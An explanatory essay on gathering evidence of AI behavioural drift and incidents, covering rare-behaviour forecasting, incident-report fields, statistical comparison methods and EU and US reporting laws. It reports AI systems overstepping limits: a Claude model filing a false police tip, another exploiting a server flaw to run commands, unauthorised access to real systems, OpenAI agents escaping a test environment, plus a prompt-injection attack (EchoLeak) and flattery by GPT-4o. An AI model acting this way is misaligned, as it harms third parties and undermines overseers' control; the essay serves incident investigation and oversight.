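A sample of a few thousand conversations will probably contain no example of something that happens once in a million. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) learn from such a sample by estimating the probability that each prompt will produce the behaviour. They either generate many replies or read the probability of a particular reply directly from the model. These estimates can distinguish a prompt with a 1 in 1,000 chance of a harmful answer from one with a 1 in a billion chance, even though both may get harmless answers on the first try.

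The forecast uses only the riskiest prompts. Let Q(*n*) be the risk level that one prompt in *n* reaches or exceeds, so that Q(1,000) is roughly the risk of the worst prompt in a thousand. Drawing on the statistics of extreme values, Jones and colleagues assume that for large *n*

−log Q(*n*) = C × *n*^(−β)

where C and β are positive constants. Taking logarithms again gives a straight line:

log(−log Q(*n*)) = log C − β × log *n*

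The researchers fit this line to the ten riskiest prompts in the sample and extend it to larger values of *n*.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the worst of 100 prompts has a risk of 1 in 10,000 (10⁻⁴) and the worst of 1,000 has a risk of 1 in 1,000 (10⁻³). The exponent has shrunk by a quarter, from 4 to 3, and under the formula it shrinks by another quarter each time the number of prompts grows tenfold.

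| Number of prompts | Exponent | Forecast risk of the worst prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 3 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 10,000 | 2.25 | 1 in 178 |
| 100,000 | 1.69 | 1 in 49 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.27 | 1 in 18 |

A developer that tested only 1,000 prompts, once each, would probably see nothing wrong. But according to the forecast, a million prompts will probably include one that produces the behaviour about once in every 18 tries.

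Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information and on multiple-choice questions about actions such as seeking power. In the misuse tests, when they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true risk 86% of the time. That margin is wide, but the forecast can still distinguish a behaviour that will probably never occur from one that will occur every day.

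The method assumes that the test prompts come from the same distribution as the prompts in real use. A viral post can quickly break this assumption, as when people copied the SupremacyAGI prompt into Copilot. Viral transcripts can't serve as the test sample, because extreme cases are overrepresented among them. The sample must also be large enough to show how the risk varies among the worst prompts. The researchers checked their forecasts only up to about a thousand times the sample size.

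In principle, researchers could use the method to study drift by treating a whole conversation history as the prompt and a failure to return to normal as the behaviour. Histories sampled at random from a company's logs would suit this better than donated ones. But the formula extrapolates only to more conversations of the same length. A researcher could use a thousand 15-turn conversations to help forecast the worst of a million like them, but not to learn what happens after 500 turns or six months of saved memories.

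### The false police tip

Forecasts and classifiers help only if someone applies them to the right records. On July 18, 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. It wrote that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description" near a street named on the page. According to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, the page described no suspect.

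Anthropic had told the model to make up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* reports that the instructions prohibited logging in, entering personal data and submitting anything destructive, but not submitting forms. Anthropic discovered the tip on September 28, 72 days after the model submitted it, and told the police on October 7.

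*Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that police found the tip in the website's records, marked as spam, after Anthropic contacted them. A search of social media would not have found the incident, because the conversation had no user to take a screenshot and the police, the only outsiders with a copy, had no reason to suspect an AI.

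The tip was one of several cases that Anthropic disclosed on October 9. In another, Claude Mythos Preview ran into an error in a university's public analysis tool, found a security flaw on the server and used it to run commands and finish its calculations. Anyone who looked only at the result would have seen a completed task. Anthropic considers the cases' real-world impact minimal.

None of this is evidence of drift. Anthropic calls most of the behaviour "persistence", meaning that Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping, not that a change lasted. The published accounts don't compare the models' behaviour before and after any trigger. The cases do show that a serious act can go unnoticed for months even when the company responsible has a full record of it.

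An earlier review shows roughly how much reading this takes. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which Claude gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that the review covered more than 141,000 records, or about one incident for every 47,000. An estimate of how often Claude breaks into systems when it can would have to count only tests in which the model could reach the internet, which this figure does not do.

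Company reviews have selection effects too. Anthropic chose which logs to search and which cases to describe, and it withheld the names of most of the organisations involved, at the request of some of them. The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards* reports that the company widened its search beyond cybersecurity tests and is still reading transcripts from other evaluations, internal use and training, so the list of cases will probably grow. Publicity may also influence such searches. Anthropic published its July findings nine days after OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of a test environment. News of one company's failure can prompt another to search its logs, and companies may be slower to look for kinds of failure that have never made the news.

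## How to collect better incident evidence

Companies hold the best records of how their chatbots behave, but users often notice a fault first. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. Those were service faults, not cases of drift, but monitors probably miss many slow changes in a chatbot's manner too. Reports therefore need to be good enough to investigate, and researchers need samples that don't depend on who chose to report.

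### What a single report should contain

Ezell and colleagues describe three kinds of information that investigators need to find the cause of an incident. Supporting a claim of drift requires more information of each kind.

| Kind of information | What it includes | What a drift claim also needs |
|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | All inputs and outputs, including the system prompt, any web pages the model read, its written reasoning and timestamps | Ordinary conversations from before the suspected trigger, and dated persistence checks after it |
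| System documentation and access | The exact model version, its settings, a log of changes, and access to the model for reruns | The version in use both before and after the shift |
| Tool information | The tools an agent had, what they returned, any errors and any stored data about the user | Copies of saved memory and instruction files from before and after |

Ezell and colleagues illustrate the problem with EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work. Hidden instructions in an email could make the assistant reveal private data. Public notices describe the attack but omit the logs and reasoning that might explain why it worked. The model may have treated the hidden text as a request from its user, or it may have identified the text as malicious and complied anyway. These two failures need different fixes, and outsiders can't tell which one occurred.

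Much of this information is too sensitive to publish. Ezell and colleagues recommend that a report include the version, basic settings and a redacted log, while the company keeps the full records for investigators who ask for them. A user may not need to send a transcript, because OpenAI's feedback form accepts a conversation's identifier, which the company can use to find its own copy.

Companies may delete the evidence before anyone asks for it. Suppose a user complains on day 45 that a chatbot has been colder since day 10. A company that keeps conversations for 30 days will have deleted everything before day 15, including all the conversations from before the reported change. Some business customers have agreements under which the company stores nothing by default, so only the customers' own records could help.

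Keeping suspicious conversations for longer solves only part of this problem. Anthropic's 2025 policy allowed it to keep detected violations of its usage rules for up to two years, and Ezell and colleagues suggest longer storage where incidents are more likely or could be more severe. That makes sense for investigating accidents, but it means bad conversations stay in the archive after ordinary ones are deleted. A company that wants to study drift should also keep a small random sample of all conversations for just as long.

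### A sample report

The form below uses the earlier example of the invented gardening chatbot that turned gloomy after talk of its retirement, but here the user reported the problem privately and then investigated it. The form borrows from the template that Sidhu and colleagues propose by labelling entries as known, estimated or unknown and describing the behaviour separately from its suspected cause.

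| Field | Entry | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Report | Follow-up, June 8; initial report sent June 4 | Known |
| How the case came to light | The user noticed it and used the app's feedback form; nothing posted online | Known |
| Model version | 3.2 on every date below, according to the company | Known |
| System prompt | Not available to the user | Unknown |
| Behaviour before | No gloomy replies in 14 gardening chats since May 1 (export attached) | Known |
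| Suspected trigger | June 3, 19:42: the user mentions that the company will retire the model in August | Known |
| Behaviour after | 19:43: the chatbot replies that it no longer cares about gardens and wants people to remember it | Known |
| Saved memory before | Six entries, judging by their dates; no copy from the time | Estimated |
| Saved memory after | A seventh entry, dated June 3: "User likes to discuss the assistant's retirement" | Known |
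| Same chat, after 30 ordinary turns | June 4: 7 of 10 replies gloomy | Known |
| New chats, same account | June 5: 6 of 10 gloomy | Known |
| New chats, seventh entry deleted | June 6: 0 of 10 gloomy | Known |
| New chats, entry restored | June 7: 6 of 10 gloomy | Known |
| New chats, another account | June 7: 0 of 10 gloomy | Known |
| Scoring | Two friends rated the replies without knowing which check they came from | Known |
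| Suspected cause | The seventh memory entry | Estimated |

The evidence that the memory entry caused the gloomy replies is fairly strong. If deleting it made no difference, a gap as large as 6 to 0 would arise by chance only about 1% of the time, and the gloomy replies returned when the user restored the entry. The other account is weaker evidence, because ten normal chats are compatible with a rate of gloomy replies as high as 26%.

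The form doesn't show that the remark about retirement caused the software to save the entry. Something else the user said that evening may have caused it. Testing this would require rerunning the conversation with a neutral remark in place of the one about retirement.

Few users would do this much work at the start. Sidhu and colleagues recommend initially asking people only for what they can reasonably provide and collecting details later. Here the initial report could have been the conversation's identifier, the time of the remark and a sentence about how the chatbot used to behave. The company could have filled in most of the rest.

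Their own template would miss some of this evidence. It requires the model version but has no separate field for earlier behaviour or saved memory. The closest it has to a persistence check is the end date, which records when the system returned to normal functioning.

### Comparing shifts with ordinary conversations

A thousand forms like this one would show where many changes occurred. To learn whether talk of retirement is riskier than talk of compost, researchers would also need to compare the reported conversations with ones that nobody reported.

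A company could search a random portion of its logs for lasting shifts, then draw conversations at random from the same logs for comparison. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 50 of 100 conversations with a shift contained an argument beforehand, as did 250 of 1,000 random conversations. The odds of an argument are 50 ÷ 50 = 1 in the first group and 250 ÷ 750 = 1/3 in the second, a ratio of 3. Because the second group is a random sample of all conversations, this ratio means a shift is about three times as likely in a conversation with an argument as in one without.

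The comparison has to account for conversation length, because longer conversations are more likely to contain both an argument and a shift. Researchers should also ignore anything said after the shift and read an equally long stretch of each comparison conversation. Otherwise, they would count arguments provoked by the shift as causes of it.

The right sample depends on where the change might occur. To study drift in the context, researchers need only sample single conversations. Drift in saved memory can appear only across a user's conversations, so they would need to choose accounts at random and follow each one for weeks. To study a change in the weights, they would compare versions of the model.

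Finding the shifts takes the most work. If one conversation in 1,000 contains a shift, a random sample of 10,000 will contain about ten. At two minutes per conversation, a person would need about 333 hours to read the sample. A language model could do the first pass, as in the existing studies of company logs, but people would have to check the conversations it flagged and a sample of the rest.

### Using each session as its own comparison

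Users who argue a lot may differ from other users in many ways. The case-crossover design avoids this problem by comparing each session with itself. Epidemiologists use it to study whether a brief trigger, such as heavy exertion, sets off a sudden event, such as a heart attack. For chatbots, researchers would look for the suspected trigger in the 20 messages just before a shift and in 20 earlier messages from the same session.

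Sessions with the trigger in both stretches, or in neither, don't affect the result. Suppose the trigger appears only in the later stretch in 20 sessions and only in the earlier one in 5. The odds ratio is then 20 ÷ 5 = 4. If the trigger were equally likely to appear in either stretch, a split at least this uneven would occur about 0.4% of the time. The estimate is still rough because only 25 sessions count toward it, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.5 to 10.7.

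The user, the product and the original system prompt are the same in both stretches, so they can't explain the difference, but how late each stretch comes in the session still can. If people argue more as a session goes on, arguments will be more common in the later stretch even if they have no effect on the chatbot.

Researchers can correct for this by examining the same positions in sessions without a shift. If 30 of those sessions have the trigger only in the later stretch and 15 have it only in the earlier stretch, time alone produces a ratio of 2. The corrected estimate is then 4 ÷ 2 = 2. Its confidence interval, about 0.6 to 6.4, includes 1, so the effect that seemed clear before the correction is compatible with no effect.

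The design also requires identifying when the shift happened. A rater who sees an argument may decide that the chatbot changed just afterwards, so raters should see only the chatbot's replies when they locate the shift. Even then, the method suits only sudden changes. It can't test whether session length causes drift, because the later part of a session always has more conversation before it.

The method also fails for sessions found through publicity. Suppose the trigger has no effect. Among all sessions with a shift, 1,000 have the trigger only in the later stretch and 1,000 have it only in the earlier one. If people post 4% of the first group but only 1% of the second, because an argument followed at once by a shift makes a good story, the posted sessions would include 40 from the first group and 10 from the second. The odds ratio would be 4 instead of 1. Comparing a session with itself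 removes differences between sessions, but it doesn't remove this bias, which depends on the order of events within a session.

### Estimating how many cases nobody found

When two sources list the same kind of incident, researchers can use the overlap to estimate how many cases appear in neither. Ecologists estimate fish populations in the same way. They mark some fish, release them, and see what share of a second catch has marks.

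Suppose users report 200 shifts, a separate search of the logs finds 150, and 30 are on both lists. The search found 30 of the 200 reported cases, or 15%. If it also found 15% of all cases, the total is 150 ÷ 0.15 = 1,000. The general formula is

estimated total = (cases on list A × cases on list B) ÷ cases on both

The two lists contain 200 + 150 − 30 = 320 different cases, so about 680 remain unseen.

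Estimating the total number of incidents from the overlap between two lists fails badly when a case's fame makes it likely to appear on both. Suppose there are 1,000 incidents, 100 dramatic and 900 dull. Press reports and a collection of social media posts each include 80% of the dramatic ones and 2% of the dull ones. Each list then has 80 + 18 = 98 cases, and they share about 64, nearly all dramatic. Multiplying the list sizes and dividing by the overlap gives 98 × 98 ÷ 64, or about 150 incidents. This estimate implies that the two lists found most of the incidents, when they missed about 870.

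To remove the bias, only one of the lists has to be independent of fame. If researchers replace the press list with a random search that finds 10% of incidents of every kind, the new list will contain 100 cases, about 10 of which will also be on the social media list. The estimate is then 98 × 100 ÷ 10 = 980, close to the true total. It is still imprecise, since 7 matches would give 1,400 and 13 would give about 750.

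Comparing two lists can also produce an estimate that is too high. The collection that Shaffer Shane and colleagues made from X contains many technical cases that the news-based AI Incident Database lacks. When lists specialise in different incidents, they share few cases, and this small overlap makes the formula overestimate how many incidents are missing from both. Failing to recognise that two descriptions refer to the same incident has the same effect. Comparing those two lists could therefore give an estimate that is too high or too low.

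### What medicine and aviation can teach

Besides collecting voluntary reports, drug regulators look for evidence that a reaction stopped when the patient stopped taking the drug and returned when the patient resumed it. The gardening user did much the same by deleting the memory entry and then restoring it.

This test is in some ways easier with chatbots. An investigator with the right access can run hundreds of copies of a conversation, whereas a doctor may not be able to restart a dangerous drug safely and can't compare a treated patient with an untreated copy.

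In other ways it is harder. A drug usually leaves the body after the patient stops taking it, but the chatbot's replies to a trigger stay in the conversation after the trigger is deleted, and they may sustain the changed behaviour. A company may also change a chatbot's model or system prompt without changing its name, whereas a pill sold under the same name normally contains the same drug. If the company made such a change between June 5 and June 6, that might be why the gloom stopped. The user restored the entry on June 7 partly to check this.

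Aviation in the United States encourages people to report safety problems by protecting those who do. NASA collects confidential safety reports from pilots and other aviation workers and removes identifying details before sharing them. The aviation regulator generally doesn't penalise people for unintentional violations that they report promptly. Many airlines also analyse recordings from routine flights, so they can compare an unusual landing with thousands of ordinary ones.

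Ezell and colleagues point to a classification of human factors in accidents that covers unsafe acts, the conditions that preceded them, supervision and the organisation as a whole. Investigators taking a similar approach would examine the chatbot's gloomy reply, but also why the software saved that memory and why nobody had tested how such memories affect later chats.

The comparison with aviation has limits too. Pilots' training helps them recognise a near miss, but a chatbot user may not know what normal behaviour looks like. A near miss also implies that an accident almost happened, so even an excellent near-miss system might not record harmless changes, such as a coding agent acquiring a favourite programming language.

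### What the law makes companies report

Current laws mostly cover severe harm. Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents. The Act defines these as incidents that lead to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. According to Sidhu and colleagues, companies have 2 days to report a serious disruption of infrastructure, 10 days after a death and 15 days in other cases.

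The amendment reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the main rules for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027, or to August 2, 2028 for systems in certain regulated products. It did not postpone Article 73. According to the law-firm briefing *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), provisions that the amendment didn't delay apply from August 2, 2026. Article 73 has therefore formally started to apply, but it will probably have little practical effect until the rules that classify systems as high-risk also apply.

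A gardening chatbot would be unlikely to count as high-risk even then. The stand-alone categories listed by the National Law Review include AI used in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. Under the amendment, if a company builds a high-risk system on its own general-purpose model, reports go to the EU's AI Office instead of national authorities. The AI Office can also order companies it supervises to keep data it needs to check compliance, which could stop them from deleting useful logs.

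Providers of the largest general-purpose models already have a separate duty to report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the law required a report when OpenAI's models escaped a test environment in July and compromised part of the AI platform Hugging Face, but may not cover future incidents.

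OpenAI also filed a report after its agents took over a dormant German wiki. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, doubts that the takeover met the legal definition of a serious incident, since no published account describes serious harm. The EU's Code of Practice, which OpenAI has signed, may have made filing easier because it states that reporting one "is not an admission of wrongdoing".

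In November the European Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about incidents. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) relays a report that the Commission wanted to know how many had happened, where they had affected the EU and how the companies had changed their safety practices. To calculate incident rates, the Commission would also need to know how many times the models had run under similar conditions.

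California's SB 53 requires developers of frontier models, the most capable ones, to report "critical safety incidents" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Three of the four categories of incident require harm that has already happened, such as an injury after a company loses control of a model. The fourth covers a model that materially increases catastrophic risk by deceiving its developer to evade controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this behavior. New York's RAISE Act now defines these incidents the same way. An earlier version of the Act set a threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage.

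A harmless lasting shift would not be reportable under any of these definitions. A lasting shift towards deceiving the developer might be reportable in California or New York before anyone was hurt, but only if it raised catastrophic risk. GPT-4o's flattery would have been reportable in the EU only if someone had linked it to a listed harm, such as serious harm to a user's health. The bug that made Claude Code forgetful probably wouldn't have been reportable anywhere.

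Gradual changes fit these laws poorly, even when they cause harm. *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* (Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz, 2026) criticises draft guidance on Article 73 for assuming that one system causes an incident in a single occurrence. An agent whose saved memories make it slightly worse each week has no obvious incident date. Sidhu and colleagues list a related open question, whether repeated failures of the same kind count as one incident or many.

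Shaffer Shane and colleagues argue that a deadline of 2 to 15 days is too long for an emergency, which may need a response within hours or minutes. It can also be too long to allow a rerun on the same model, since OpenAI began withdrawing the flattering version of GPT-4o within four days.

### Near misses and records of change

Safety-critical industries often monitor near misses, but Sidhu and colleagues find no widely adopted equivalent for AI. They note that some researchers want mandatory reports of near misses and of all incidents, however minor. Such reports would reveal more early warnings but also give regulators far more to read.

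The Code of Practice partly addresses this problem. Hennis finds that the AI Act never mentions near misses, while the Code mentions them three times. For example, a company must fully reassess its safety framework if serious incidents or near misses suggest that the risks are no longer acceptable. The Code also lists monitoring public forums and social media as a method companies may use. This could help a company notice problems sooner, but incident counts based on it would have the same publicity bias as any other collection of posts.

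A dated record of developer-side changes would be more useful than a required report of every lasting shift, which would make little sense because nearly every new model release causes one. Sidhu and colleagues recommend that companies log every model update, change to safety features and change in an agent's access to tools, in a form that reveals tampering. If companies published even the dates, a user who thought an argument had changed a chatbot could check whether an update had arrived the same day.

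Voluntary reporting practices vary among AI developers. Sidhu and colleagues examined 11 developers' published safety frameworks and found that six explicitly described channels for reporting problems. The others may have channels that their frameworks don't describe, but a user who doesn't know about a channel is more likely to post a screenshot on X.

Outside researchers may also need to probe a product in ways its terms forbid. Ezell and colleagues, citing Longpre and colleagues (2025), call some AI reporting processes underdeveloped. Companies could help by promising not to suspend or sue researchers who test in good faith and report privately, and by giving them a way to request reruns on the original version.

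### Privacy, secrecy and effort

Collecting better evidence of drift requires keeping more conversations for longer, many of which are intimate. Following an account for weeks is particularly intrusive. Removing names helps, but Sidhu and colleagues cite research showing that attackers can sometimes recover sensitive information from anonymised data. They also acknowledge that their principles conflict because collecting less data protects privacy but makes an incident harder to trace.

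Some studies don't require releasing any messages. The case-crossover calculation needs only two counts, so a company could analyse sessions internally and publish the counts with its definitions of the trigger and the shift. Outsiders would have to trust the company's classifications unless an independent auditor checked a sample. For rarer or more personal cases, users could consent to share their own records, although the people who agree may differ from those who don't.

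Secrecy is a harder obstacle, because a system prompt may contain commercially valuable instructions and attackers could use a log to repeat an exploit. Ezell and colleagues note that companies are also unsure what liability they take on by documenting incidents, and that there is no secure, dedicated system for sharing such detailed records. Giving the records only to regulators would protect secrets, but regulators may lack the expertise to analyse them.

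A company can keep its system prompt secret and still prove later that it hasn't altered the text. It can publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the prompt, a short code that anyone with the text can compute but no one can practically reverse. An investigator who later receives the prompt can compute the code again and check that it matches. The same method works for a memory file if someone saves a full copy of each version.

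These tasks vary greatly in effort. Saving the model version and a copy of the memory takes almost no effort if the software does it automatically. The gardening user's persistence checks took 40 new chats and ten questions in the old one, perhaps an afternoon's work. Following thousands of random accounts for months would need staff, legal review and a company willing to publish dull results. Companies could begin by adding a button that saves the version, settings and current memory when a user reports a problem. They could also save the same data from a few randomly chosen accounts that have reported nothing.
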